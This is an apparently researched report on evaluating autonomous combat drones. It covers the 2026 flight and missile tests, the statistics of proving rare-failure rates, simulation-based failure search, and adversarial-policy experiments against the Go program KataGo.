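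Anduril called the event "an end-to-end, beyond-line-of-sight strike". The launch is good evidence that a distant human's order can pass through the software to the weapon, and that the missile can leave the aircraft safely. It does not show that the aircraft can find a target with its own sensors, because Lattice received a ready-made target track. The Air Force did not release the missile's distance from the digital target or the number of earlier attempts, if any.

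Other countries had already used real targets. In December 2025, a Turkish Kizilelma drone fired two missiles, one of them at a target drone, and an Australian MQ-28 Ghost Bat then destroyed a jet-powered target drone with an AIM-120, according to Trevithick's report on the American launch. A hit on a target drone is only one result, but it tests the missile's seeker and guidance against a real object, which the July launch could not do.

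General Dale White said the July test gave "operational validation" that a CCA can carry out the firing sequence. The same U.S. Air Force release called it developmental testing, which is the better description. Military, civilian and contractor staff of the 412th Test Wing's combined test force worked on the launch, which took place in secluded airspace with nobody trying to interfere.

The YFQ-42A followed with a launch at a digital target from its internal bay, a first for a CCA, as Stassis (2026) reported in *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition* on 1 December. Firing from a bay is harder than firing from under the wings, where the YFQ-44A carries its missiles, because the doors have to open into fast-moving air and the missile has to get clear of the turbulence around them. An AIM-120 weighs about 160 kilograms, so the autopilot also has to handle a sudden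 change in weight and balance when it leaves, a problem related to the one behind the April crash. The launch is therefore a useful check on the flight software, although it covers only one combination of fuel, speed and height.

### Exercises and flights with fighters

While the YFQ-42A was grounded, the Experimental Operations Unit continued its April exercise with the YFQ-44A at Edwards. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Edwards hosts Collaborative Combat Aircraft exercise* (2026), the airmen worked beside the 412th Test Wing and concentrated on deploying and maintaining the aircraft. No opponent appears in the public accounts. Such an exercise can show whether a small crew can prepare a jet quickly at an unfamiliar base, which matters to a squadron but involves hardly any of the tactical software.

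In late June the unit took an MQ-28 to Rota, in the Northern Mariana Islands, for the multinational exercise Valiant Shield, according to Tran's *21st AEW, EOU demonstrate expeditionary MQ-28 operations during Valiant Shield 2026*. Boeing listed eight types of aircraft that the drone flew alongside, including the F-35A, the F-15EX and the E-3 radar aircraft, according to Military Embedded Systems' *Collaborative combat aircraft flown in Exercise Valiant Shield 2026 by Boeing* (2026). The list doesn't show how closely the aircraft worked together, because flying alongside an E-3 could mean using its radar picture in an attack or only sharing the same airspace.

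The unit then flew the YFQ-44A from Creech Air Force Base in Nevada for several days. It flew multiple sorties, worked with crewed aircraft in the local airspace and ran simulated scenarios, according to MeriTalk's *Air Force Tests Collaborative Combat Aircraft in Operational Exercise*. AIN's *U.S. Air Force Extends Collaborative Combat Aircraft Trials* (2026) called this "operational testing" and noted that the Air Force had not said which crewed fighters took part. The setting was closer to real operations than a test range, but this was an experiment by the unit and not a formal operational test.

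Both CCA types flew in formation with crewed fighters over the summer. By September the FQ-42A was doing so regularly, and *General Atomics FQ-42A Vengeance CCA Now Flying Together With USAF Fighters* (Trevithick, 2026) described actual teaming trials as the next step. The fighters did not control the drones on those flights. The flights were still useful because a pilot needs to know that an uncrewed jet will hold its position before relying on it for harder tasks.

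The Air Force also planned to include CCAs in Emerald Flag, which would be their first large-scale exercise (Trevithick 2026, *USAF's Fighter Drones To Make Debut In A Large Scale Exercise*). Aviation Week's *U.S. Air Force Prepares To Put Its CCAs To The Test* also described the preparations, including plans to advance the autonomy software. These September articles describe what the Air Force intended to try, so they can't show how the aircraft performed. A later statement that CCAs "took part" would add little unless it also reported how many of the planned sorties they flew and which tasks they failed.

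In early October, an F-22 pilot gave "high-level tactical directives" to a single YFQ-44A in flight, and the aircraft's autonomy software carried out dynamic manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks, according to D'Urso (2026) in *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time*. General Atomics had paid for a similar flight with its older MQ-20 a year earlier, but this one was a government event and used a Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA). Anduril had first tested the connection in software-in-the-loop and hardware-in-the-loop tests. The Air Force and Anduril announced the flight together. The participants included the 412th Test Wing, the 422nd Test and Evaluation Squadron from Nellis and the Experimental Operations Unit, according to 曾 (2026) in *首次！座艙中直接下達指令 美F-22空中即時指揮YFQ-44A*. It is encouraging that testers who will later judge the system saw it early.

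The flight showed that the link works from a fighter's cockpit. The "high-level" orders could have been anything from "patrol here" to "attack that group from the north", and the second leaves far more for the software to decide. The combat was simulated, so nobody was jamming the link or chasing the F-22 while its pilot gave the orders.

More new combinations flew in the autumn. Stassis (2026), in *Northrop Grumman’s YFQ-48A CCA completes first fully autonomous flight*, described a flight by Northrop Grumman's YFQ-48A as the aircraft's first fully autonomous one. The Air Force Research Laboratory and the Experimental Operations Unit flew an XQ-67A, an experimental General Atomics drone related to the YFQ-42A, over the Nevada Test and Training Range, according to Singsit (2026), in *AFRL, ACC fly XQ-67A drone to test autonomous teaming*. Operators learned something about teaming from an aircraft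 that isn't going into production. This is an inexpensive way to try ideas, but results from an XQ-67A don't automatically apply to an FQ-42.

On 10 November, Stassis (2026) reported in *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* that Shield AI's Hivemind had flown CCAs in formation and used tactics for fighting beyond visual range. This is the public event closest to the CCA's main job. Its value as evidence depends heavily on how the targets behaved. A long-range attack that works perfectly against targets holding a steady course may fail when they turn away, jam the radar or shoot first. Its value also depends on how much the software decided for itself, since aircraft following a planned attack can look just like aircraft that worked one out.

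In every 2026 CCA event for which the Air Force or its contractors have described the opponent, it was simulated. The X-62A and the Gripen E have flown against real fighters, but both carried pilots.

### Demonstrations and tests

Most of these events were demonstrations, which succeed if something works once. The organisers can choose the day, the task and what to announce. A test requires fixing the task, conditions, number of repetitions and pass mark in advance, and counting the failures.

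Suppose a company wants to show that its aircraft can carry out a fighter pilot's order. It allows up to three attempts and will announce the result as soon as one succeeds. If the aircraft gets the order right 95% of the time, the company will almost certainly have a success to announce. If the aircraft gets it right only 60% of the time, the chance is still 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%, so the announcement hardly helps a reader distinguish the two aircraft.

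If testers give 20 orders and require at least 18 correct responses, an aircraft that responds correctly 95% of the time has about a 92% chance of passing, and one that responds correctly 60% of the time has less than a 1 in 200 chance. The test separates the two because testers count failures as well as successes. This kind of test reveals little about a fault that appears once in a thousand flights, but it can distinguish a dependable function from one that worked by luck.

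The 2026 events could lead to tests of this kind. The pass marks below are invented.

| Event | What it showed | A test that could follow |
|---|---|---|
| The two missile launches | Both CCA types can release an AIM-120 | Fire at ten real target drones from different heights, speeds and turns; at least eight missiles must pass within lethal range |
| F-22 flight, October | A fighter pilot can direct one YFQ-44A | Eight pilots give 25 orders each; the aircraft must carry out at least 190 of the 200 correctly |
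| Formation flight, November | CCAs can fly together and use long-range tactics | Fly 30 fights against crewed fighters, with an unannounced loss of the data link in ten; no aircraft may break minimum separation |

Thirty fights or ten missiles would be expensive, and a programme this young would probably fail some of these tests. Demonstrations are a sensible way to begin, because there is no point in repeating a task 200 times before anyone knows it can work at all. But officials are wrong to treat the first success as if it were the later test, and White comes close to doing so with the phrase "operational validation".

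The X-62A flights fall in between. The team repeated the dogfights, varied the starting positions and had specific safety rules to measure against. But it changed the software throughout and did not publish the number of dogfights or a pass mark.

### Measuring a pilot's workload

A CCA that flies well can still fail if directing it takes too much of a fighter pilot's attention. Testers commonly measure workload with the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire that a pilot fills in after the task. The pilot rates six things from 0 to 100: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and how badly the task went. The pilot then goes through the 15 possible pairs and chooses which of the two contributed more to the workload. The overall score is

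W = (w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w₆r₆) / 15

where each r is a rating and each w is the number of times that the pilot chose that item. A pilot might rate mental demand at 80 and choose it five times, time pressure at 70 (four times), effort at 60 (three), poor performance at 40 (two), frustration at 30 (once) and physical demand at 20 (never). The score is then about 65.

A workload score of 65 means little on its own, since another pilot may rate the same work at 50. Testers learn more by having the same pilots fly the same mission with and without the CCA and comparing the scores. They also need measurements that don't rely on memory, since a pilot may report that the work was easy despite having missed two radio calls. These measurements include how long the pilot takes to answer a radio call, how far the fighter drifts from its assigned height and where the pilot is looking.

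Workload also limits how many aircraft one person can direct. If giving an order takes 15 seconds and the aircraft then works alone for two minutes, a person with no other job could in theory direct (120 + 15) / 15 = 9 aircraft. A fighter pilot who can spare a quarter of their time could direct two. If enemy jamming or confusing behaviour makes the aircraft need a new order every 30 seconds, the same pilot could not keep up with even one. The October flight involved a single YFQ-44A and simulated tasks, far from the conditions needed to establish how many CCAs a pilot can manage.

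### Measuring trust

General Mark Kelly, a former head of Air Combat Command, insisted that fighter pilots would resist using CCAs unless they were satisfied that the aircraft were trustworthy and safe to fly with. ACE therefore set out to increase pilots' trust. But more trust is an improvement only if the software is reliable enough to justify it. Calibrated trust means a pilot relies on the aircraft when it is likely to be right and steps in when it is likely to be wrong.

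ACE studied pilots' trust in the software directly. In 2021 DARPA described how University of Iowa researchers fitted L-29 training jets with sensors that tracked the physical responses of the pilot in the rear seat and the direction of their head and eyes. A safety pilot in the front seat flew the jet by following the software's instructions, which made it appear that the software was flying. The rear-seat pilot managed a simulated battle, and the researchers took it as a sign of low trust if that pilot kept looking up to check on the flying. This measure doesn't depend on the pilot's stated opinion, but a pilot may also look up out of habit or because they feel sick.

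Testers can measure whether pilots' trust in the aircraft is justified only by comparing what the pilots do with what the aircraft gets right. Suppose three pilots supervise a CCA that makes 200 decisions in a series of trials, and 20 of those decisions are wrong.

| Pilot | Wrong decisions stopped, out of 20 | Right decisions stopped, out of 180 | Appropriate responses overall |
|---|---|---|---|
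| Well calibrated | 18 | 9 | 94.5% |
| Too trusting | 4 | 1 | 91.5% |
| Too suspicious | 19 | 90 | 54.5% |

The second pilot let 16 of the 20 errors through, but the overall percentage makes that pilot look nearly as good as the first. Testers therefore have to report the two kinds of mistake separately. If the software is good, they also have to insert errors on purpose, usually in a simulator or with a safe margin in flight, because the software will make too few on its own to show how a pilot responds.

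How long a pilot takes to step in also matters. Kendall argued that a human who tries to intervene in a dogfight will lose. In a long-range fight, the pilot may have a minute to stop a bad decision, so the same pilot and software could be safe together at 40 miles but dangerous at two.

The X-62A's record of no safety takeovers is hard to interpret for the same reason. The agents may have flown well, or the pilots may have been slow to take over, though test pilots aboard the aircraft have strong reasons to act in time. A CCA's supervisor is not aboard and has other work to do. Frequent software updates add another difficulty, because what a squadron learned over fifty sorties about when to step in may not hold for the new version.

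## How much testing can establish about rare failures

A trial of 20 orders can expose an aircraft that gets four in ten wrong. Serious accidents are thousands of times rarer than such errors, so a test programme can run for years without one even if the software isn't safe enough.

### What a clean record is worth

Suppose each flight has a chance p of a serious failure, and the result of one flight doesn't affect the next. The chance of n flights without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is large, a long clean record would take a lot of luck. Statisticians look for the value of p at which a clean record would happen only one time in 20:

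(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Testers can then have 95% confidence that the true chance of failure is below this limit, meaning that the method sets the limit too low at most one time in 20. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so the limit is close to 3/n when n is large, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

The X-62A made 21 flights, and its safety pilots reported that they never had to take over from the learned agents. The formula gives an upper limit of about 13% on the chance that a flight would need a takeover. If agents needed a takeover on one flight in 100, the chance of 21 flights without one would be 81%. At one flight in 1,000, it would be 98%. The 21 flights are therefore good evidence against a very high takeover rate, but they can hardly distinguish between these two lower rates.

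If an aircraft has accidents at a constant rate of λ per flight hour, the chance that it flies T hours without one is e^(−λT), which falls to 5% when T is about 3/λ. To show with 95% confidence that an aircraft has fewer than one serious accident per 100,000 hours, testers therefore need about 300,000 flight hours without one. A single aircraft flying nonstop would take 34 years to reach that total, and a fleet of 150, each flying 200 hours a year, would take ten years.

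One accident during the test raises the total requirement to about 474,000 hours. A good aircraft may also fail the test by chance. An aircraft with a true rate of one accident per 200,000 hours, half the target rate, has only a 22% chance of flying 300,000 hours without an accident.

The Air Force can measure the accident rates of its existing aircraft directly because they fly so many hours. In the 2023 fiscal year, its crewed aircraft had 1.18 Class A mishaps per 100,000 hours and its uncrewed aircraft had 2.91, according to Air Force Times. Class A is the military's category for the worst accidents, including those that kill someone or destroy an aircraft. Showing with 95% confidence that a new aircraft's rate is no higher would take about 254,000 accident-free hours for the crewed rate and 103,000 for the uncrewed rate. The crewed rate is a demanding standard for a CCA because it includes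 transports and tankers, which generally crash less often than fighters. It also changes from year to year. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Aviation Mishap Task Force to Examine ‘Concerning’ Rise in Incidents* (2026) reports that the service had its fewest Class A mishaps in a decade in 2025.

An air force could reasonably accept more crashes from a cheaper, uncrewed jet. If it would tolerate one loss per 5,000 hours, 15,000 hours without a loss would be enough. But the same reasoning doesn't apply to a collision with a crewed fighter or a missile fired at the wrong aircraft. Testers therefore need a separate target for each kind of failure, with the strictest targets for the failures least likely to appear in testing.

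### Where the assumptions break down

The formula assumes that every flight tested the same software. The X-62A team changed an average of nearly 5,000 lines of code per flight. If it had flown seven versions three times each, the last version would have had only three flights without a failure, which gives an upper limit of 63% on its failure rate per flight. The three flights of Sweden's Gripen E could not establish a tighter limit for the agent that flew it.

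The flights also have to be independent. Suppose testers fly the same ten test cards 30 times each, with no failures. The formula gives an upper limit of 1% for 300 flights. But if the software does the same thing every time it flies the same card, the testers have effectively run only ten trials, and the limit is 26%. The right limit is probably in between, because the wind and the fuel load vary even when the card doesn't. The Department of Defense says in its 2025 guidebook on autonomous systems that repeating one condition reveals some of a system's variability but doesn't adequately describe how it performs across all conditions.

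Finally, the mix of conditions in testing has to match the mix in use. Suppose the software fails on 0.01% of flights without jamming and on 5% of flights with it. If 2% of test flights include jamming, the overall failure rate in testing is 0.11%. In a war where half the flights meet jamming, it is 2.5%. Testers who record the two rates separately can recalculate the total for a different mix. They can't do this for an enemy who looks for the conditions in which the software fails and then creates them.

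### The classic results on critical software

Two papers from 1993 apply these limits to the most critical software, such as an airliner's flight controls. Such software is usually required to fail catastrophically less than once per billion flight hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system that may fail once in a billion ten-hour missions. Testers running one copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see a failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would wait 114 years.

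The two NASA engineers also checked whether testers could save time by fixing bugs as they found them and extrapolating the improvement. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to under 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would need 23 repairs to reach the target, and finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years of testing.

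Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explained why software reliability improves more slowly as testing continues. Faults that cause frequent failures appear early, and engineers remove them. The remaining faults are harder to find, and removing each one improves reliability less. In tests of one command and control system, total test time grew nearly twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, but the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

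Their best-known result is that an observer who starts with no relevant knowledge and sees software run for 1,000 hours without failure should give it only an even chance of running another 1,000 without failure. The observer would have to see a billion failure-free hours before giving the software an even chance of another billion.

A target of one accident per 100,000 hours is 10,000 times less strict than the airliner standard, and Butler and Finelli would class it as "moderate reliability". A large fleet could eventually show in service that it meets the target, but the two prototypes and early production aircraft can't do so before the Air Force has to decide on fielding.

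Others have since read a fixed numerical limit into the 1993 argument. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) rejected this reading, saying that the limit depends on the system, the available evidence and how much testing someone can pay for. Ashmore (2014), who worked at Britain's defence laboratory, argued similarly in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can put a number on software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. He added that those who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

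### Credit for earlier evidence

The natural objection is that nobody tests an aircraft in complete ignorance. Its engineers have built others, and some of its code may have flown for years. Bayesian statistics gives a way to count this earlier evidence. In Littlewood and Strigini's version, the chance of surviving another t hours after t₀ hours without failure is

R(t) = ((b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t))^a

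where a and b represent what the observer believed before the test. Setting a = 1 and b = 0 gives the ignorant observer's even chance when t equals t₀. Each earlier failure-free hour that the observer accepts as relevant then adds one to b.

Suppose a new drone has flown 2,000 hours without a serious failure, and an older one with similar software has flown 100,000. The estimate of the new drone's failure rate depends on how much of the older drone's record counts as evidence about the new one.

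| Share of the old hours counted | Chance of no failure in the next 1,000 hours | Upper limit on the failure rate (95% probability) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | One per 670 hours |
| A tenth | 92% | One per 4,000 hours |
| All | 99% | One per 34,000 hours |

The new drone's own record is the same in every row, so the differences come entirely from a judgement about how similar the two drones are. Littlewood and Strigini gave a more extreme example. If testers need to show a median time to failure of a million hours but can test for only 1,000 hours, they have to believe before they start that the median is roughly a million hours.

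That belief is justified only if the old and new software are alike in the ways that affect failure and the old system did similar work in similar conditions. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that there was no convincing way to measure how similar two software products were. The old record also has to include the failures. If a contractor reports its successful flights more fully than its crashes, adding the reported hours to b will make the new aircraft look safer than it is.

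A developer's good reputation gives only limited assurance about its next product. For an observer who started with no opinion of the company and has seen it succeed n times out of n, the chance that its next product also succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After five good products in a row, there is still a one in seven chance that the sixth is bad. General Atomics had many years of experience with uncrewed aircraft when its new autopilot caused the YFQ-42A crash. That experience was relevant to how carefully the company worked, but it couldn't establish that the new code was correct.

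The Pentagon's operational testers are interested in this approach because they have few flights of their own. *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation* (Freeman, Kerr and colleagues, 2023), written for their office, describes Bayesian methods that combine contractor, developmental, simulation and operational results. *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (2024) explains that combining them is difficult in practice because different organisations run the tests, for different purposes and with different degrees of realism. A simulated hour should count for less than a flown one, but somebody has to decide how much less. An independent tester should publish the result for several plausible weights, as in the table, so that readers can see how much it depends on that choice.

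### Choosing test conditions

Testers can also learn more from the same number of flights by choosing the conditions well. Suppose they have 16 flights to study four factors: jamming, height, the number of targets and the time of day. If they start from a standard flight and change one factor at a time, they have five conditions with about three flights each, so they must judge the effect of jamming by comparing three flights with three others.

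In a designed experiment, testers fly each of the 16 possible combinations of conditions once. Eight flights have jamming and eight don't, and every other factor is split the same way, so all 16 flights help to measure each effect. The testers can also discover interactions, such as jamming that causes trouble only at low altitude. Pentagon regulations require scientific test methods of this kind, and the 2025 guidebook recommends choosing each round of tests based on the results of the last. With only 16 flights, the experiment can measure what usually makes performance better or worse, but it is unlikely to reveal a failure that happens once in 10,000 flights.

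Flying every combination of settings soon becomes impossible. Ten factors with three settings each have 59,049 combinations, and the Department of Defense estimates that an autonomous system could easily face billions or trillions. Combinatorial testing aims only to cover every pair of settings at least once. The ten factors have 405 such pairs, but each test covers 45, so fewer than 20 well-chosen tests can cover them all. These tests will expose any fault that two settings reliably cause together. They may miss a fault that needs four settings at once, or one that depends on a value between those tested, such as a height of 7,300 metres when the tests used 5,000 and 10,000.

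Coverage of conditions is different from code coverage, which measures how much of a program's code the tests have run. Code coverage is useful for hand-written rules, because a line the tests never ran may contain an obvious mistake. It is of very little use for a neural network, which runs nearly the same code for every input. The network's behaviour depends on the numbers it learned, so one flight can run all the code without revealing what the network does in other conditions.

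Neither method requires a simulator, but testers usually run most of the combinations in one because flights are expensive. The results then depend on the simulator responding correctly to each factor. If it models jamming as a simple loss of signal, a test labelled "jamming, low height" won't cover an enemy transmitter that sends false positions.

### Searching for failures

Simulation has changed the problem that the 1993 papers described. Sun and Tan's air-combat simulator ran at 104 times real time on a desktop computer. At that speed, 300,000 simulated hours would take about four months, or little more than a day on 100 computers. Littlewood and Strigini acknowledged in 2011 that faster computers had made very long tests possible, but said the important doubts were now about the test equipment and the method for deciding whether each result is correct. For example, a program that checks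 only for collisions will pass every flight in which the aircraft misses another by a metre, however many flights are simulated.

Running many simulated fights gives tight limits on how likely an outcome is in the simulator. In Sun and Tan's experiment, a learned policy with the wrong controller settings won none of its 960 fights in a simulated F-22. By the rule of three, its chance of winning was below about 0.3% per simulated fight. Its chance in a real F-22 could be quite different.

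Random simulation is also a slow way to find rare failures, since nearly every run is uneventful. Adaptive stress testing searches for them instead. A second program controls the disturbances in the simulation, such as wind, sensor errors and the movements of other aircraft. Researchers first used the method on ACAS X, a system that warns airliners of collisions. The search program often uses reinforcement learning, earning a reward when the software under test fails and losing points for unlikely disturbances. In simplified form, it looks for the sequence of disturbances x₁, x₂, … that makes this sum as large as possible:

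log p(x₁) + log p(x₂) + … , provided that the software fails

Here p(x) is the probability of each disturbance. Suppose an aircraft will hit another one after either a freak gust with a probability of one in a million, or three successive sensor errors, each with a probability of one in ten. If the errors are independent, their combined probability is one in 1,000, so the search will rank them above the gust. This gives engineers a specific and fairly plausible failure to study and fix. However, the method doesn't measure how often the software fails, and a search that finds no failures may have missed some.

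The 2025 guidebook recommends boundary search, which means looking for conditions in which a small change has a large effect on the result. If a simulated aircraft avoids a collision with a data delay of 80 milliseconds but not with 90, testers should try delays around those values in flight. The guidebook adds that the simulation must be sufficiently representative. For example, no search inside the learned interceptor's training simulation could have found the aggressive manoeuvres the interceptor made after passing its target, because the simulation ended too early.

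### Estimating how often they happen

Importance sampling does estimate the rate of a rare failure. Testers make dangerous conditions much more common in the simulator than in reality, then give each failure a smaller weight to correct for this. If p(x) is the real probability of condition x and q(x) is its probability in the simulator, the estimate from N runs is

P(failure) ≈ (1/N) × the sum of p(x)/q(x) over the runs that failed

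Suppose a severe gust affects one landing in 1,000, and the software crashes in 10% of those landings and in no others. The true crash rate is then one in 10,000. In 1,000 ordinary simulated landings, testers would have about a 90% chance of seeing no crash.

Now they put a gust in half of the landings. About 500 of the 1,000 runs have one, and about 50 of those crash. Each crash has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, so the estimated crash rate is 50 × 0.002 / 1,000, or one in 10,000, which matches the true rate. The estimate's typical error is about 14%. Ordinary simulation would need more than 500,000 landings to be as precise.

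The estimate is accurate only if the simulator reproduces what a gust does to the aircraft and the testers know how common severe gusts are. If one landing in 100 really has a severe gust, the true crash rate is ten times the estimate, and running more simulations won't reveal the mistake. The method can also produce a precise but badly wrong answer when there is a second cause of failure. If ice on the wings also causes crashes but hardly ever appears in the simulated landings, the testers will miss that danger even if they measure the danger from gusts accurately.

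Engineers can estimate the probability p(x) of ordinary weather conditions from years of records, but nobody knows how often an enemy will jam a particular frequency or attack from a particular direction. Testers can still use importance sampling to compare two versions of the software under the same assumptions, but they shouldn't present the result as the probability of failure in a war.

### Carrying evidence across an update

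All of this evidence applies to a particular version of the software, and retraining a neural network can change any of its behaviour. *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation* notes that random starting values and the random order of the training data make results hard to reproduce. Two networks trained on the same data can therefore behave differently in rare situations even if their average scores are equal.

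Littlewood and Strigini warned that there is no upper limit to the harm a bad fix can do. Even a small chance of a bad fix matters. Suppose the old version had a serious failure on one flight in 10,000, and engineers think there is a 2% chance that the fix has introduced a fault that causes a serious failure on one flight in 100. The expected failure rate roughly triples, to about one in 3,400. To rule out such a fault with 95% confidence, the team would need about 300 flights of the new version without a serious failure, however many flights the old version had completed.

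Some test evidence remains useful after the autonomy software changes, including the recorded flights, the scenarios, the checks on the simulator and the results for any unchanged component. Engineers can also feed the old version's recorded sensor data into the new one and compare the outputs. If the outputs match closely, the old flights are decent evidence about the new version in those conditions. If the new version would have turned left where the old one turned right, the rest of the recording is no longer a good guide, because the aircraft would have been somewhere else.

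Software that keeps learning in service would be even harder to test, because it could change after every flight. The Department of Defense says that test results for such a system describe it only as it was when tested, and that the system might gradually lose its training for rare but important situations. It also says that such systems are not yet widespread.

Testers using autonomy performance growth curves, another method in the 2025 guidebook, treat a series of versions as one improving product. They count events such as major failures, losses of control and incorrect decisions, plot them over time and fit a curve. Programme managers can then estimate when the system will be good enough, or see that it is falling behind.

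A common model for such curves is N(t) = kt^β, where N is the total number of failures after t hours of testing. If β is below 1, failures are becoming less frequent. Suppose an aircraft's software makes 20 incorrect decisions in its first 100 hours and another 20 in the next 300. Then k is 2 and β is 0.5, so the failure rate is 1/√t per hour, which at 400 hours is one incorrect decision every 20 hours. If the trend continues, the rate will fall to one every 100 hours after a total of 10,000 hours of testing.

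That forecast is useful for a common problem, but for a target of one failure per 100,000 hours, the same curve gives an impractical ten billion hours of testing. The forecast also depends on each new version continuing the trend, although a retrained network might suddenly do much worse. The guidebook notes that most of these models do not account for changes in the environment. If a programme moves from quiet patrols to flights under jamming, its curve may get worse even as the software improves, and a move to easier flights will improve the curve without any progress in the software. A growth curve should therefore come with a record of the conditions behind each point.

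## Tests against an opponent who adapts

An enemy looks for an aircraft's weaknesses, so a good average score can hide a serious problem. Suppose testers attack a CCA in simulation equally often from each of the twelve clock directions. It survives 98% of the attacks from eleven directions and 40% of those from the twelfth, for an average of about 93%. An enemy who learns this will attack from the twelfth direction whenever possible, and the survival rate will fall towards 40%.

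### Exploitability

Game theorists measure this kind of weakness as exploitability. It is how much the best-informed opponent can gain against a strategy, above what that opponent would get if both sides played perfectly:

e(π) = max over σ: u(σ, π) − v

Here π is the strategy under test, u(σ, π) is the average payoff to an opponent who uses strategy σ against it, and v is the opponent's payoff under perfect play.

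In rock-paper-scissors, a win can count as 1, a loss as −1 and a draw as 0, which makes v zero. Against a mixed pool of opponents who play each move equally often, a player who always plays rock wins a third of the games, loses a third and draws a third. A player who chooses at random also breaks even, so a test against the pool can't distinguish the two. But an opponent who notices the pattern will play paper and beat the rock player every time. Always playing rock therefore has an exploitability of 1, the highest possible, while random play has an exploitability of 0. A player who plays rock 40% of the time and the other moves 30% each loses an average of 0.1 per game to an opponent who always plays paper.

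*Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) warns that tests against fixed opponents can reward brittle programs that exploit those opponents' particular flaws. In small games, researchers can calculate the best possible opponent exactly. Air combat is too complex for that, so they train an opponent against the policy being tested and measure how often the opponent wins. The result is only a lower limit on the policy's exploitability, because a better opponent may exist.

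League training, which some air-combat researchers use, reduces the problem but does not remove it. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared policies for the fighting game Street Fighter. League play and a related method produced policies that were harder to exploit than one trained in the single-player game. But every policy eventually lost more than half the time to an opponent trained specifically to exploit it.

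### The Go experiments

The best-known experiments of this kind used Go, a board game in which players surround territory and capture each other's stones. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, learned by playing against itself and is stronger than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained adversaries to beat it. Each adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It could query KataGo's neural network about any position but had no access to the numbers inside it.

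The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the computer rules. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, or looking ahead. Training the adversary took 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo. After the researchers added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing early, this adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

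The researchers repeated the attack against the repaired program and got a second adversary that used a different method. It lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. This adversary also beat the original KataGo, even when KataGo searched far more than it needs to beat the best humans.

| KataGo's search steps per move | Games won by the adversary | Games played |
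|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

More search helped KataGo, but searching 10 million steps takes over an hour per move on a good home computer. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stayed above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring.

The adversary beats KataGo and KataGo beats professionals, but even amateurs can beat the adversary, as in rock-paper-scissors. A tester who ranked all the players by their average results would have put the adversary near the bottom and missed the danger it posed to KataGo.

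The adversary won only 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs that it had never trained against. But Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned the trick by studying the adversary's games and then won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo bot on a public server, according to the team's page *Human games*.

### Attempts to repair KataGo

In December 2022 KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from ring positions. By May 2023 the original adversary won none of 50 games against a version using 32 search steps. But after more training against repaired versions, the adversary won 47% of 400 games against the same version using 4,096 search steps.

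In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three repairs to Go programs by training new adversaries against each. The results below are for programs using 65,536 search steps per move.

| Repair | Games won by a new adversary |
|---|---|
| Longer training on ring positions | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and repair | 42% |
| A different kind of neural network, the vision transformer | 78% |

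All three adversaries still used rings, but the rings differed in size and in the stones inside them. Those differences mattered little to a human defender but were enough to defeat the repaired programs. Another adversary found a new way to trick KataGo into giving away two stones for no reason. This adversary won 91% of games against a December 2023 version of KataGo using only 512 search steps.

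The program with the vision transformer had a new network but had learned in much the same way, so its failure makes self-play a likely cause. Because rings are rare in normal games, a program that mostly plays itself gets little practice with them.

Tseng and colleagues found that defending against a fixed attack is easy. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) tested a network combining old and new designs against such an attack. Over 720 games from ring positions, the network lost to the original adversary 24% of the time, compared with 70% for a conventional network. That is an improvement, but nobody in that experiment retrained the adversary against the new network, and KataGo had also looked safe until someone trained an adversary against it.

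In Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, KataGo's creator discussed circular groups as something Go programs still struggle with.

In a July 2026 match, KataGo faced a different kind of adaptation from Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked human player, who had a two-stone head start worth about 17 points. Shin lost the first game badly, then chose an opening that left KataGo less room to catch up and won the second by 4.5 points, according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). He also won the third, as 강 (2026) reported in *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*. The results suggest that a skilled opponent can find a better plan after a single defeat, without copying the ring trick, though three games with a head start don't show that Shin is the stronger player.

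### How much carries over to air combat

An air-combat policy trained through self-play can have the same kind of gap as KataGo, even if its win rate is high. Testers should therefore train new opponents against the finished policy, and repeat this after every repair.

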